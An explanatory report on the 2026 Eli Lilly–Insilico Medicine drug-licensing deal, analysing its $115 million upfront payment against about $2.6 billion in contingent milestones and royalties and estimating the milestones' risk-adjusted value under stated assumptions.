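# Upfront and contingent payments in the 2026 Eli Lilly–Insilico Medicine deal

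## What did Lilly and Insilico agree in March 2026?

On 29 March 2026 Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company that designs drugs with artificial intelligence, announced a licence and research agreement with the American drugmaker Eli Lilly. Insilico could receive about $2.75 billion under the agreement. Lilly owed $115 million of that for signing. The remaining 96% or so is due only if drugs that no one had yet tested in people get through trials, win approval and sell. Royalties would be additional.

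### The two companies

Lilly, based in Indiana, sells Mounjaro for type 2 diabetes and Zepbound for obesity. Both contain tirzepatide, and their success has raised Lilly's market value to about $1 trillion. The company has been spending the proceeds on other firms' science. *Eli Lilly and Insilico Medicine forge $2.75bn AI-driven R&D pact* (Kartal Allen, 2026) reports that Lilly made 16 AI-focused deals in 2025, then acquired Ventyx Biosciences for $1.2 billion and Orna Therapeutics for $2.4 billion in early 2026. Both acquisitions were much larger than the $115 million in the Insilico deal.

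The upfront payment was large for Insilico. Alex Zhavoronkov founded the company in 2014, and its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 30 December 2025, three months before the Lilly announcement. Insilico Medicine's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026), released on the same day as the deal, reports $56.2 million in revenue for 2025, $81.4 million in research and development spending, and $393.3 million in cash at the end of the year. The upfront payment equals about two years of revenue at the 2025 rate, or about 17 months of research and development spending. It is also close to the total upfront payments, up to $130.3 million, from Insilico's earlier deals for seven of its own drugs.

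Lilly was already a small shareholder in Insilico. It was among the 15 "cornerstone" investors who committed in advance to buy shares in Insilico's stock market listing. Cooley's *Insilico Medicine Announces HK$2.28 Billion IPO* (2025) puts their combined subscription at $115 million, the same amount as the later upfront payment, but the two sums are unrelated. Lilly invested $5 million for about 0.28% of the company, according to HEAL Security's *Lilly Grows AI Footprint with Up-to-$2.75B Insilico Collaboration*, a repost of an article from the trade magazine GEN.

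### From a target to an approved drug

Most of the money in the agreement depends on how far drugs travel along a fixed route, so the route needs a short description.

A project usually starts with a target, most often a protein, that plays a part in a disease and that a drug molecule can bind to. Chemists look for compounds with measurable activity against the target ("hits"), improve the promising ones into "leads", and refine the leads until one molecule, the preclinical candidate, looks good enough to justify formal safety testing. The criteria in Insilico Medicine's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) are potency, selectivity, behaviour in the body, safety margins and how practical the molecule would be to develop. On an earnings call in August, Insilico Medicine (2026) described a candidate as one step short of clinical trials and said it usually nominates one only after 28-day studies in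 at least two species.

The remaining step is to complete the further laboratory and animal studies that regulators require, then apply for permission to test the drug in people (an investigational new drug application, or IND). Three clinical phases follow. Phase I tests safety and tolerable doses in healthy volunteers or patients. Phase II tests the drug in a limited group of patients to look for side effects, find the best dose and get a first measure of whether it works. Phase III tests it in many more patients, usually across many sites, to produce enough data to assess efficacy and safety statistically. If the results are good, the company asks regulators for approval to sell the drug.

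A preclinical program is a project to develop a drug that no one has yet tested in people. Insilico's published pipeline chart classes everything from the first identification of a target to the last animal study as preclinical, so a licence to "preclinical" drugs could cover molecules that are nearly ready for human trials or molecules much earlier in development.

Insilico's software suite, Pharma.AI, is used mainly in the early part of this route. It helps researchers choose targets, generates molecules to fit them, and predicts how those molecules will behave. By Insilico's account, getting from target discovery to a preclinical candidate takes it 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 4.5 years by traditional methods. Those figures don't include the three clinical phases that a candidate must still go through.

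### What Lilly had already bought from Insilico

The March 2026 agreement was the third between the two companies. The first, late in 2023, was a software licence that let Lilly's scientists use Insilico's Pharma.AI suite in their own discovery work. HEAL Security lists Lilly among the users of the suite's Generative Chemistry application, which designs small molecules from scratch.

The price of that licence is not public, but it cannot have been large. Insilico Medicine reported total software revenue of $4.9 million and 181 subscribers in its annual report for 2025.

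In November 2025 the companies added a research collaboration, an agreement to look for new drugs rather than license existing molecules. This time Insilico would generate, design and optimise compounds against targets set under the agreement, and would be eligible for more than $100 million, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Insilico and Lilly enter $100 M research and licensing collaboration* (2025). The companies gave no separate figure for the upfront payment, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money was guaranteed.

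The November and March totals also do not measure quite the same thing. Insilico's wording of the November terms includes an upfront payment, milestone payments and royalties on sales in the "over $100 million", while the $2.75 billion of March 2026 excludes royalties. Some coverage misses this difference. BioSpace's *Lilly Doubles Down on Insilico's AI Medicines, Bets up to $2.75B*, for example, describes the November deal as up to $100 million plus royalties. The March total is more than twenty times larger on any reading.

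Zhavoronkov described the sequence as a move "from tools to collaboration to assets" in an interview for *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration*. This describes the contracts accurately, except that the third agreement includes another research collaboration as well as the assets.

### The two parts of the March 2026 agreement

In its stock exchange announcement, Insilico Medicine set out two things that Lilly would get.

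One part of the deal is a licence that gives Lilly exclusive worldwide rights to develop, manufacture and sell certain oral drugs that Insilico already had in preclinical development. Selling rights to another company in this way is called out-licensing. Because the rights are exclusive, Insilico cannot sell them to anyone else. Some of Insilico's other deals cover a smaller territory, such as a December 2025 licence for a single anaemia drug in Greater China only. Lilly will lead the development from now on.

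The other part of the deal is joint research on multiple programs against targets that Lilly picks. Insilico will contribute Pharma.AI, and Lilly will contribute its experience in development and in the diseases concerned. This part resembles the November 2025 agreement. The programs may not have had any molecules when the companies signed.

Insilico Medicine (2026) issued a press release on the same day with the same terms and slightly more detail. Its subtitle refers to "a portfolio of programs spanning multiple therapeutic areas", so the licence covers more than one drug. In an interview, Zhavoronkov called the licensed assets "actual drug candidates", which suggests molecules late in preclinical work, though he was speaking loosely.

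The announcement does not make clear whether the licence covers every disease the drugs might treat. It describes the drugs as "in preclinical development for certain indications", meaning certain diseases or conditions. This may only describe what Insilico was developing the drugs for, or it may limit the licence, so that Lilly can sell them for some diseases and Insilico keeps the rights for the rest. Reuters' *Insilico Medicine secures $2.75 billion drug collaboration with Eli Lilly* (2026) follows the second reading and describes a licence "for selected disease areas". The difference could matter a good deal if a drug turns out to work in several diseases.

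### How the $2.75 billion divides

The agreement provides for three kinds of payment. Lilly owes the upfront payment for signing the contract, whatever later happens to the drugs. A milestone payment is a fixed sum that Lilly owes when a drug reaches a stated point in development, regulatory approval or sales. A tiered royalty is a percentage of a drug's net sales, at a rate that changes as annual sales pass set levels. Milestone payments and royalties are contingent because Lilly owes them only if stated events occur.

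A deal's headline value is the most it could pay in upfront and milestone payments, normally excluding royalties. The upfront share is the upfront payment divided by the headline value.

| Payment | Amount | Share of headline value |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront payment | $115 million | 4.2% |
| Milestone payments, if every one falls due | about $2,635 million | 95.8% |
| Headline value | about $2,750 million | 100% |
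| Tiered royalties | undisclosed percentages of net sales | outside the headline value |

For each dollar that Lilly owed at signing, then, it might come to owe almost 23 more in milestone payments.

The $2.75 billion total includes the $115 million upfront payment, but not every report subtracted that payment when giving the milestone figure. Developments Today's *A new biotech deal keeps AI drug discovery in the dealmaking spotlight* described $115 million upfront "and approximately $2.75 billion in potential milestone payments", which would make the total $2.865 billion. BioPharma Dive wrote that Lilly could pay up to $2.75 billion if milestones are achieved, which could refer to the milestones alone or to the whole deal. Kartal Allen put the milestones at $2.63 billion, which is correct to within rounding.

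Insilico's wording shows that the $2.75 billion total includes the upfront payment. The company lists that payment first, followed by milestones that "could bring the total deal value to approximately USD2.75 billion", and then introduces royalties with the word "plus". It counted the same way in the results it published on the same day, which gave the maximum contract value of its earlier drug deals as $2,174.8 million, made up of $130.3 million upfront and $2,044.5 million in milestones.

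The error makes little difference to the upfront share. If the milestones alone came to $2.75 billion, the share would be 4.0% instead of 4.2%. The reported total is also approximate, which adds about as much uncertainty. A true total between $2.7 billion and $2.8 billion would put the share between 4.1% and 4.3%. All of these figures round to 4%.

Companies often combine the upfront payment with near-term payments, which are early milestones or fees they expect to collect soon, and publish a single figure, which makes deals harder to compare. In January 2026, for example, Insilico announced up to $32 million in "upfront and near-term R&D payments" from the French drugmaker Servier. In March, pharmaphorum's *Lilly puts up to $2.75bn into Insilico alliance* reported that Servier had paid $32 million upfront. The Lilly figure does not appear to have this problem, since Insilico calls the whole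 $115 million an upfront payment.

The headline value is also a maximum rather than an estimate. According to pharmaphorum, Lilly would pay the full $2.75 billion only if the drugs met every development, regulatory and commercial objective. The contingent part's worth at signing was its risk-adjusted net present value, which is the sum of the future payments, each multiplied by its probability and discounted for the time until it is due. Accounting separately distinguishes cash from revenue. If a company has received money but cannot yet count it as revenue because it still owes work or a handover, it records the money as a contract liability.

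In its 29 March results, Insilico put the combined value of its significant deals since 2021 at more than $4.6 billion. In the annual report that followed, it raised the figure to more than $7.5 billion. The Lilly agreement accounts for nearly all of the increase, and almost all of that agreement's value is in milestone payments that Lilly may never owe.

### What the companies have not disclosed

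Insilico published a summary of the contract in a voluntary announcement, but not the contract itself. The summary leaves out most of what an outsider would need to value the deal.

It does not give the number of licensed drugs or research programs. The companies have not named the targets or diseases either, although the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the licence includes a GLP-1 drug for diabetes. The $2,635 million is the total for all the programs, so the average would be $527 million per program if there were five and about $264 million if there were ten.

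BioSpace reported that the partners also gave no breakdown of the contingent payments, so outsiders don't know how much depends on early events, such as the start of a first trial, and how much on large sales many years away. The partners haven't disclosed the royalty rates, the sales levels at which those rates change, or the termination terms, which would show how easily Lilly can drop a program and what happens to the rights if it does.

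Insilico did not say in its announcement who will hold the rights to the results of the joint research or who will pay for it. The licence it described covers drugs already in preclinical development. Kartal Allen wrote that Lilly will hold exclusive rights to any candidates that come out of the agreement. That would be a common arrangement, but the announcement does not confirm it for candidates from the joint research.

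Insilico has not said how much of the $115 million upfront payment is for the licensed drugs and how much is for the research, or how the milestones are divided between the two. The 4.2% upfront share therefore combines two shares that could be very different. If, to use invented numbers, the licensed drugs accounted for $100 million of the upfront payment and $1 billion of the headline value, their upfront share would be 10%. The research programs would then have $15 million upfront out of $1.75 billion, or less than 1%. Other splits that also fit the published terms would give quite different percentages.

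## When do milestones and royalties fall due, and why do both sides accept them?

The Lilly contract is not public, but some older drug licences are. Companies listed in the United States must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they usually black out the payment amounts. In response to a freedom of information request, the SEC (2018) released a May 2014 contract between Ligand Pharmaceuticals and Omthera Pharmaceuticals with the amounts visible. The sums are far smaller than Lilly's, but the contract has the same main parts: an exclusive worldwide licence, joint research, milestone payments and tiered royalties. Terms like these are standard in drug licensing, but outsiders cannot tell which of them Lilly and Insilico adopted.

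### From the first patient to the first sale

Ligand could modify a drug so that it stayed inactive until a liver enzyme cut the modification off. Omthera wanted to apply the method to omega-3 fatty acids. It owed Ligand a $100,000 management fee within 30 days of signing, fees for two Ligand employees' time, and $1 million if a compound worked in animal tests. Later payments fell due as a compound advanced toward approval.

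| Event | Payment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First patient joins a Phase I trial | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| First patient joins a Phase II trial | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| First patient joins a Phase III trial | $4.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Omthera applies for US approval | $7.5 million | $15.5 million |
| First US sale | $15.0 million | $30.5 million |
| First sale in France, Germany or the UK | $8.0 million | $38.5 million |
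| First sale in Japan | $5.0 million | $43.5 million |

Most of these triggers are steps the buyer takes. Omthera pays when it enrols a patient or files an application, which it will normally do only if the previous stage went well. Almost two-thirds of the total, $28 million, falls due only after the drug is on sale. Omthera owes each milestone payment just once, for the first product to get that far, so a second successful compound would bring Ligand more royalties but no further payments for the same milestones.

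Drugs sometimes skip a stage of development. On its August earnings call, Insilico Medicine reported that Chinese regulators had let its most advanced drug, rentosertib, go straight from Phase IIa to Phase III. A seller whose drug does well enough to skip a stage could lose the milestone payment tied to that stage. To prevent this, the Omthera contract requires that when a compound reaches a later milestone, Omthera also make any earlier milestone payments it has not yet made.

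The enrolment of a first patient is easy to verify, but some contracts tie a milestone to a result, and the two sides can then disagree about whether the drug achieved it. In one Delaware case, the first milestone depended on five criteria, and the parties disputed two of them. The buyer, Alexion, had ended the drug program and refused to pay. The judge found that the trial data satisfied the milestone and awarded the sellers' representative $130 million. That contract was for the purchase of a company, but licences can contain the same kind of milestone.

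### Payments for high sales

The Omthera contract has no payments for reaching a given level of annual sales. Many larger licences do, and the "commercial" milestones in the Lilly deal are probably of this kind. A typical clause sets several sales thresholds, each with its own payment. Law Insider, a database of contract wording, reproduces one under which each payment is due only once per product. If sales pass two thresholds in the same year, both payments fall due that year.

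Sales milestones can account for nearly all of a deal's headline value. Kailera Therapeutics' *Form 10-Q* (2026) describes the American company's licence to drugs, including obesity treatments, from the Chinese drugmaker Hengrui. Kailera paid $100 million upfront in cash. It could owe up to $200 million in clinical and regulatory milestones and up to $5.7 billion in commercial ones, which make up 97% of the possible milestone payments. The share was lower in the research deal AstraZeneca announced in 2025 with another Chinese company, CSPC. AstraZeneca offered up to $1.62 billion in development milestones and up to $3.6 billion in sales milestones, which make up 69% of the total for milestones.

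If Lilly's milestones were split as in either of these contracts, between $1.8 billion and $2.5 billion of the $2.635 billion would depend on how well the drugs sold. However, two contracts cannot establish a norm, and obesity drugs have unusually large potential sales.

### How royalties work

Each rate in a tiered royalty applies only to the sales within its tier, as with income tax bands. Suppose a contract sets 8% on the first $500 million of a year's net sales, 10% on the next $500 million and 12% on anything above $1 billion. If the drug's net sales that year are $1.5 billion, the seller earns $40 million, plus $50 million, plus $60 million, for a total of $150 million, or 10% of sales.

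The Omthera contract sets two royalty rates, 5% on net sales up to $2 billion and 7.5% on sales above that. In the contract's own example, Omthera would owe $171.25 million on net sales of $2.95 billion, or 5.8% overall. If no Ligand patent covered the product, both rates would fall by a quarter.

"Net sales" means the amount invoiced, minus discounts, rebates, returns, taxes and some shipping costs. If a drug has $2 billion in invoices and $500 million in rebates, royalties are due on $1.5 billion. Omthera owes royalties in each country until the last relevant patent there expires or ten years after the first sale there, whichever is later. It reports and pays every quarter. Ligand may have an independent accountant audit Omthera's records once a year. Ligand pays for the audit unless the accountant finds an underpayment of 5% or more.

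Lilly's royalty rates are undisclosed, but Insilico has given two ranges for its usual rates, neither specifically about Lilly. During the August call, Leah Liu, its head of capital markets, said that royalties run from "high single digits all the way to the mid-teens" for most of its deals. Later in the same call, Insilico told an investor that they were in "the high single digits or low double digits". The ranges differ only at the top. Liu may have included the highest sales bands, which few drugs reach, while the later answer described more typical rates. On sales in the top band, a royalty of 15% instead of 12% would bring in another $30 million for every $1 billion.

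### How a headline value adds up

A company calculates a deal's headline value by adding the upfront payment to the largest possible milestone payments for every program, disease and sales threshold. The same drug may trigger another payment when it enters trials or wins approval for a second disease. Under a licence from Ligand to Viking Therapeutics, reproduced on Law Insider, Viking owes some milestones for each disease, up to three. The stated maximum for one class of compounds is $225 million.

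Potential milestone payments add up quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that each drug in a deal can earn $80 million in development and regulatory milestones for its first disease and $40 million for each of two more. Each drug can also earn $40 million when annual sales reach $500 million, $100 million at $1 billion and $200 million at $2 billion. The maximum is $500 million per drug, or $2.5 billion for five drugs. The seller collects the full amount only if all five drugs win approval for three diseases and each reaches at least $2 billion in annual sales.

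Suppose that one of the five succeeds, in one disease, with sales that peak at $700 million a year, and that the other four fail before earning anything. That would be a respectable outcome for most small companies. The seller collects $120 million in milestones, less than 5% of the maximum. At the royalty rates in the earlier example, it also collects $60 million each year at peak sales, so two such years match the drug's total milestones. The headline value therefore greatly overstates the milestones a seller is likely to receive, and it leaves out royalties, which may be the most valuable part of a successful deal.

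### What the buyer controls after signing

Most payment triggers depend on the buyer's decisions. Omthera had sole authority over clinical development, manufacturing and marketing, and paid for all three. A joint committee advised on the research, but Omthera could settle any deadlock. After the research period, Ligand's main source of information was a progress report at least once a year.

The seller's main protection is the buyer's promise to use "commercially reasonable efforts". Omthera's contract defines these as the reasonable, diligent and good-faith efforts that are normal for a similar objective in similar circumstances, and states that Omthera does not promise to succeed. The parties could still disagree about whose normal practice counts, because a large company may normally drop a drug that a company with nothing else to sell would pursue for years.

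The promise is also narrow. Omthera had to make these efforts for at least one product in the United States. It could drop every other compound, and it did not have to attempt the European and Japanese launches, which carried $13 million of the milestones. Kailera must also use commercially reasonable efforts to advance the programs it licensed, but it agreed not to pursue competing products for two years as well. A seller with enough bargaining power can therefore get some protection against a buyer that prefers another drug.

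Licences also commonly let the buyer terminate without giving a reason, after a few months' notice. The seller normally keeps what it has received and may get its drug back, though the drug will have lost patent life and some of its reputation. The Omthera contract gives the buyer a termination right that could end even the two-year research program early.

Lilly has previously used its freedom to leave a deal. In 2017 it paid Nektar Therapeutics $150 million upfront for rights to an immune drug, rezpeg, in a deal worth up to $400 million, according to pharmaphorum's *Nektar says Lilly got it wrong on eczema drug rezpeg*. Lilly returned the rights in 2023, after the drug failed a Phase II trial in lupus and Lilly decided against a Phase III trial in eczema. Nektar sued that year for breach of contract, Reuters reported. In its complaint, quoted by MedCity News, Nektar alleges that Lilly's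 effort "waned dramatically" after Lilly bought a competing eczema drug, lebrikizumab, and that Lilly then mishandled the analysis of rezpeg's trial data.

Those are Nektar's allegations, and a failed lupus trial is an ordinary reason to lose interest in a drug. But the case shows that enforcing the promise can take a seller years. Nektar's chief executive was still testifying before a jury in September 2026, three years after the company sued, according to Daily Journal's *Nektar tells jury Lilly acquisition doomed drug partnership* (2026).

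On the August call, five months after selling Lilly the rights to its preclinical drugs, Insilico said that a large buyer might take a drug to Phase II and then give it low priority. For that reason, it said, a medium-sized buyer without 100 other programs can sometimes be a better choice.

### Who should bear the risk?

Sellers agree to wait for most of the money even though the buyer controls so much. The usual explanation is that contingent payments share the risk. If Lilly paid a fixed price at signing, it would bear the whole loss when a drug failed, whereas milestones shift part of that loss to Insilico.

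Risk sharing explains why Insilico would want an upfront payment, but it does not explain the milestones. In economic theory, the side that can bear risk more easily should take it, and here that is Lilly. *Milestone Payments or Royalties?* (Crama, De Reyck and Degraeve, 2008) notes that small biotechnology companies tend to avoid risk because they have little cash and few drugs, while large drugmakers can spread their losses over many projects. Insilico is less fragile than most sellers, with 33 drug candidates nominated by August, but it is still much smaller than Lilly. On this argument alone, Lilly should have paid a moderate price at signing and nothing later.

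Some buyers agree to milestones and royalties because they are short of cash, though Lilly was not. Kailera was a young private company when it licensed Hengrui's drugs, and it could not have paid billions of dollars at signing. It paid Hengrui partly in its own shares.

### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Crama and her co-authors offer a better explanation, using a model in which the seller and the buyer can disagree about how likely a product is to succeed. They began with a real negotiation in which the British company Phytopharm had such a disagreement with others.

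Let *p* be the buyer's estimate of the chance of success and *q* the seller's. The buyer pays *m*₀ at signing and spends *c* on development and *x* on marketing. If the drug succeeds, it brings in sales of *s*(*x*), and the buyer pays a milestone *m*₁ and a royalty at rate *r*. With all sums in present values, the buyer expects to make

−*c* − *m*₀ − *x* + *p*[(1 − *r*)*s*(*x*) − *m*₁]

and a seller that is indifferent to risk expects to receive

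*m*₀ + *q*[*m*₁ + *r* *s*(*x*)].

Each extra dollar of milestone payment has an expected cost of *p* dollars to the buyer and an expected value of *q* dollars to the seller, where *p* and *q* are the buyer's and seller's estimates of the chance that the drug reaches the milestone. If the buyer puts that chance at 10% and the seller at 20%, a $100 million milestone has an expected cost of $10 million to the buyer and an expected value of $20 million to the seller, so both prefer it to $15 million at signing. If the estimates are reversed, the expected cost is $20 million and the expected value is $10 million, so both prefer the $15 million at signing.

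The model therefore predicts contingent payments when the seller is more optimistic than the buyer. Insilico is plausibly more optimistic than Lilly, since its managers speak of future "trillion-dollar" drugs. But milestones make up 96% of the deal's headline value and a much smaller share of its expected value, because most drugs fail, so the size of the contingent part does not prove that the two companies disagree widely.

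Royalties do some harm in this model because the buyer keeps only part of each extra dollar of sales and so spends less on marketing. With a 10% royalty, it stops when another dollar of spending would bring in less than $1.11 of expected sales, instead of $1.00. A milestone is a fixed sum, so it doesn't reduce marketing. Crama and colleagues find that the best contract needs no royalty when the seller knows the buyer's estimate and can set the buyer's marketing effort in the contract.

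Royalties are useful when the seller does not know how highly the buyer rates the drug. The buyer has an incentive to sound doubtful, because that lowers the price. A royalty gives the seller a share of the sales if the buyer was secretly optimistic and invests heavily. The seller can also offer a choice of terms. In the paper's example, the buyer can pay either $10 million at signing and nothing more, or $5 million at signing plus a $2 million milestone and a 5% royalty. A buyer that expects large sales will tend to choose the first option.

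The model assumes that the seller sets the terms and the buyer can only accept or refuse, which may not describe a negotiation with a company as large as Lilly. It also has a single research stage, so the buyer never has to decide halfway whether to continue. In practice, a milestone can affect that decision. A buyer that expects to gain $3 million by starting Phase III will stop if starting it triggers a $4 million milestone. *Step by step* (Crama, De Reyck and Degraeve, 2013) extends their earlier work to projects with several stages.

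### What the seller knows about its molecules

Insilico has worked with its molecules longer than Lilly has and may know of weaknesses that are hard to find in the data. A buyer that fears this will pay less at signing and more once the drug has been shown to work. Milestones protect the buyer from a bad purchase and let the seller of a good drug eventually get a fair price.

The seller's advantage is probably smaller than this suggests. According to Insilico, 60 to more than 100 people usually examine a molecule and its data before a buyer licenses it. The buyer also has private knowledge about its rival projects and how it would sell the drug. In the model by Crama and her co-authors, the buyer rather than the seller has the hidden information.

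The seller also chooses which drugs to offer. On the August call, Insilico said it did not want to license its most valuable drugs cheaply and would rather wait for competing bids, though it might license others cheaply. A careful buyer could conclude that drugs offered early are not the ones the seller values most, and insist that most of the payment depend on results. But Insilico said this after the Lilly deal, and did not say how it had ranked the drugs Lilly licensed.

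If buyers worry about quality, a seller might try to show confidence by agreeing to wait for its money. Crama and her co-authors cite a 1990 model by Gallini and Wright in which the owner of a good invention accepts part of its payment in royalties, while the owner of a bad one demands a fixed fee. The argument works only if the owner of a weak drug would refuse the same terms. With $115 million due at signing regardless of results, such an owner might well accept them. Contingent payments are also so common that a buyer learns little from a seller's agreement to them. The amount of upfront money Insilico turned down in exchange for larger milestones or royalties would be better evidence, but neither company has disclosed it.

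In the research part of the deal, where Insilico still has work to do, milestones also give it more reason to put its best people on Lilly's targets than full payment at signing would. This applies only to the early milestones, because once Lilly takes over a molecule, Insilico can do little to bring about an approval or a billion dollars in sales.

### The option to stop

Paying in stages appeals to Lilly because it can buy rights to several drugs, learn more about each, and keep paying only for those that still look good. With a fixed price, it would pay for the failures too. This flexibility is more valuable when the drugs are early in development and nobody knows which will work.

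The seller can also benefit, since a buyer that can stop cheaply may take on more programs. But the buyer may stop for reasons unrelated to a drug's quality, such as a change of strategy or the purchase of a rival product, and the seller still loses its milestones. A larger upfront payment would compensate Insilico for that risk but do little to reduce it, because money already spent should not affect whether Lilly continues.

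### The announced figure

Both companies may also have wanted a large headline value to announce. Bloomberg's *Insilico Shares Surge on AI Drug Development Deal with Eli Lilly* (2026) reported that Insilico's shares rose as much as 15% when the market opened after the announcement. The headline value may not have caused the rise, since an upfront payment worth two years' revenue and a third contract with Lilly were each good news on their own.

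Insilico often cites such totals. On the August call, Liu said its 16 licensing and collaboration deals were worth a combined $11 billion. The company had realised $308 million of that by the end of June, and Liu described the rest as money still "to capture". Many of the deals were only months old, so the low share collected is not a sign of failure.

Lilly has less to gain from publicity, although a reputation for large deals may attract other sellers. The milestones are binding, so Lilly would not promise them carelessly, but they are a cheap concession in a negotiation. If Lilly thinks a drug has a 2% chance of reaching $2 billion in annual sales, adding $100 million to the milestone for reaching that level has an expected cost of $2 million, or less after discounting for the delay. Insilico can still add the full $100 million to the figure it announces.

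## What was the contingent part worth on the day of signing?

The payment schedule in the Lilly deal is not public, so any estimate of what the contingent part was worth in March 2026 depends on a hypothetical schedule. With ordinary success rates and a typical split between early and late payments, the $2,635 million in milestones was worth about $52 million, less than half the upfront payment. The estimate falls to $14 million under more pessimistic assumptions and rises to $118 million under more optimistic ones.

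### The formula

The value of the agreement to the seller on the day of signing is

*V* = *U* + Σ *pᵢMᵢ* / (1 + *r*)^*tᵢ* + *R*

*U* is the upfront payment. *Mᵢ* is the size of milestone payment *i*, *pᵢ* is the chance that it ever falls due, and *tᵢ* is the number of years until it does. The discount rate *r* is the yearly return that money could earn elsewhere at similar market risk. Σ means adding up the terms for all the milestones. *R* is the present value of the royalties, calculated by weighting and discounting each year's expected royalty in the same way.

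Suppose a drug has a 5.7% chance of being approved 11 years from now, and approval triggers a $90 million payment. At a discount rate of 12%, that possible payment is worth 0.057 × $90 million / 1.12¹¹, or about $1.5 million, today.

Courts use similar reasoning. In the Alexion dispute, the judge also found that the buyer had broken its promise to use commercially reasonable efforts on a program with up to $800 million in milestone payments. The court then set damages by weighting each milestone payment by its probability, according to Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025*.

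According to Edwards, in *Biopharma Milestone Payments*, drugmakers once pressed for discount rates of 30% or more when negotiating with small biotechnology companies, which made milestones and royalties look nearly worthless and weakened the seller's case for more of them. Rates in such negotiations later fell to the mid-teens, while large drugmakers used 10% to 12% internally. The lower rates suit this formula better because *pᵢ* already accounts for the risk of failure, which a 30% rate would largely count again.

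The upfront payment was worth its full $115 million at signing, which is 4.4% of the $2,635 million in milestones. If the average milestone dollar was worth less than 4.4 cents on 29 March, the upfront payment was worth more than all the milestones together.

### How often do drugs get through?

A licensed candidate must first pass the last laboratory and animal studies. On its August call, Insilico Medicine put the traditional failure rate at this stage at about 30%, citing a 2010 paper by Steven Paul.

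The review article *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* gives success rates of 52% in Phase I, 28.9% in Phase II, and 8.1% from Phase I to approval. These imply a rate of about 54% for Phase III and regulatory review combined. The rates come from earlier studies, are given without sample sizes, and cover drugs in general, so the true rates for small molecules may differ by a few points. Combined with Paul's figure, the 8.1% rate implies that about 5.7% of preclinical candidates are approved, or one in 18.

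The odds are worse for a project that doesn't have a molecule yet. Zhavoronkov told investors that a program starting from a novel target has historically had less than a 1% chance of reaching approval. Some of Lilly's joint research programs may have odds closer to that than to one in 18, although Lilly picks the targets and may prefer familiar ones.

Trials are also slow. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) reports a median clinical development time of 10 years in 2025. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) gives an average of 10.5 years from Phase I to approval. Both figures are for drugs that reached approval. Some of that time passes between trials, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that those gaps grew by three months.

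The table below divides the 10 years among the phases. A dagger (†) marks an assumed figure, here and in the later tables.

| Stage | Chance of passing | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Final preclinical studies | 70% | 1 year† |
| Phase I | 52% | 2 years† |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 3 years† |
| Phase III and regulatory review | 54% | 5 years† |
| Phase I to approval | 8.1% | 10 years |

Five years for the last stage roughly matches Insilico's plans for rentosertib. The company expected to dose the first Phase III patient in September 2026 and have the main results by 2029. It would then have to apply for approval and wait for a decision.

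### A portfolio of five programs

Suppose the deal covers five programs† with equal shares of the milestones†, or $527 million each. To divide each share between development and sales, the example uses Goodwin's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), which draws on the law firm's database of more than 200 life sciences licences and collaborations. In the median 2025 deal for a discovery-stage or preclinical program, development milestones made up 33% of the total value and sales milestones 64%. The example therefore assigns $177 million to development and approval and $350 million to sales.

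Edwards studied 1,073 drug alliances signed since 1998 whose payment terms were public. He found that Lilly put an average of 51% of its development and regulatory milestones at first approval, the highest share among the 15 largest drugmakers. His data are old but specific to Lilly, so the example assigns $90 million of the $177 million to first approval. The other amounts are assumptions. The example also assumes that 40%, 20% and 10% of approved drugs reach annual sales of $500 million, $1 billion and $2 billion, respectively, and that 80% of drugs with a first approval go on to win the other approvals.

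| Event | Payment per program† | Years after signing† | Chance | Value at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I starts | $5 million | 1 | 70% | $3.1 million |
| Phase II starts | $12 million | 3 | 36% | $3.1 million |
| Phase III starts | $30 million | 6 | 10.5% | $1.6 million |
| First approval | $90 million | 11 | 5.7% | $1.5 million |
| Approvals in other major markets | $40 million | 12 | 4.5%† | $0.5 million |
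| Annual sales reach $500 million | $50 million | 14 | 2.3%† | $0.2 million |
| Annual sales reach $1 billion | $100 million | 15 | 1.1%† | $0.2 million |
| Annual sales reach $2 billion | $200 million | 17 | 0.6%† | $0.2 million |
| Total | $527 million | | | $10.4 million |

Five such programs are worth $52 million, or 2.0 cents per milestone dollar. That is less than half the break-even.

The payments for starting Phase I and Phase II make up 60% of the contingent part's value at signing, though they are only 3% of the $527 million. Sales milestones account for two-thirds of the money but only 6% of the value. A $5 million payment next year at 70% odds is worth about 19 times as much as a $200 million payment due if a drug reaches $2 billion in sales.

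Most of the reduction comes from the risk of failure rather than from delay. Without discounting, the expected payments would total $107 million, which is 4% of the maximum and still less than the upfront payment.

The expected value does not depend on having five programs. Ten programs with half the milestones each would give the same figure, though the outcome would vary less. If the five programs succeed or fail independently, there is a 75% chance that none wins approval and a 57% chance that none reaches Phase III. In most outcomes, then, Insilico would collect at most a few tens of millions of dollars in milestones. The expected value is higher because there is a small chance of a very successful drug.

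### Which assumption matters most?

In the next table, one input at a time moves to its low or high setting while the others stay at their middle settings. The last column gives the resulting value of all five programs' milestones.

The 40% to 65% range for Phase I and the high figure for Phase II are historical averages from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review. The discount rates follow Edwards.

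| Input | Low | Middle | High | Value of milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching Phase I | 40%† | 70% | 90%† | $30–67 million |
| Phase I success | 40% | 52% | 65% | $43–61 million |
| Phase II success | 20%† | 28.9% | 40% | $45–60 million |
| Phase III and approval | 45%† | 54% | 65%† | $50–54 million |
| Approved drugs reaching $500 million / $1 billion / $2 billion in sales | 20 / 10 / 5%† | 40 / 20 / 10%† | 60 / 40 / 20%† | $50–54 million |
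| Years until Phase I starts | 3† | 1† | 1† | $41–52 million |
| Discount rate | 15% | 12% | 10% | $46–57 million |
| All of the above together | $14 million | $52 million | $118 million | |

Among these inputs, the chance of reaching Phase I matters most, because every later payment depends on it. The two parts of the deal also differ most on this input. A licensed candidate that needs one more year of animal studies could be near the high setting, while a research program without a molecule could be below the low one. The chance of a blockbuster barely affects the value of the milestones, even though blockbuster payments make up most of the headline value.

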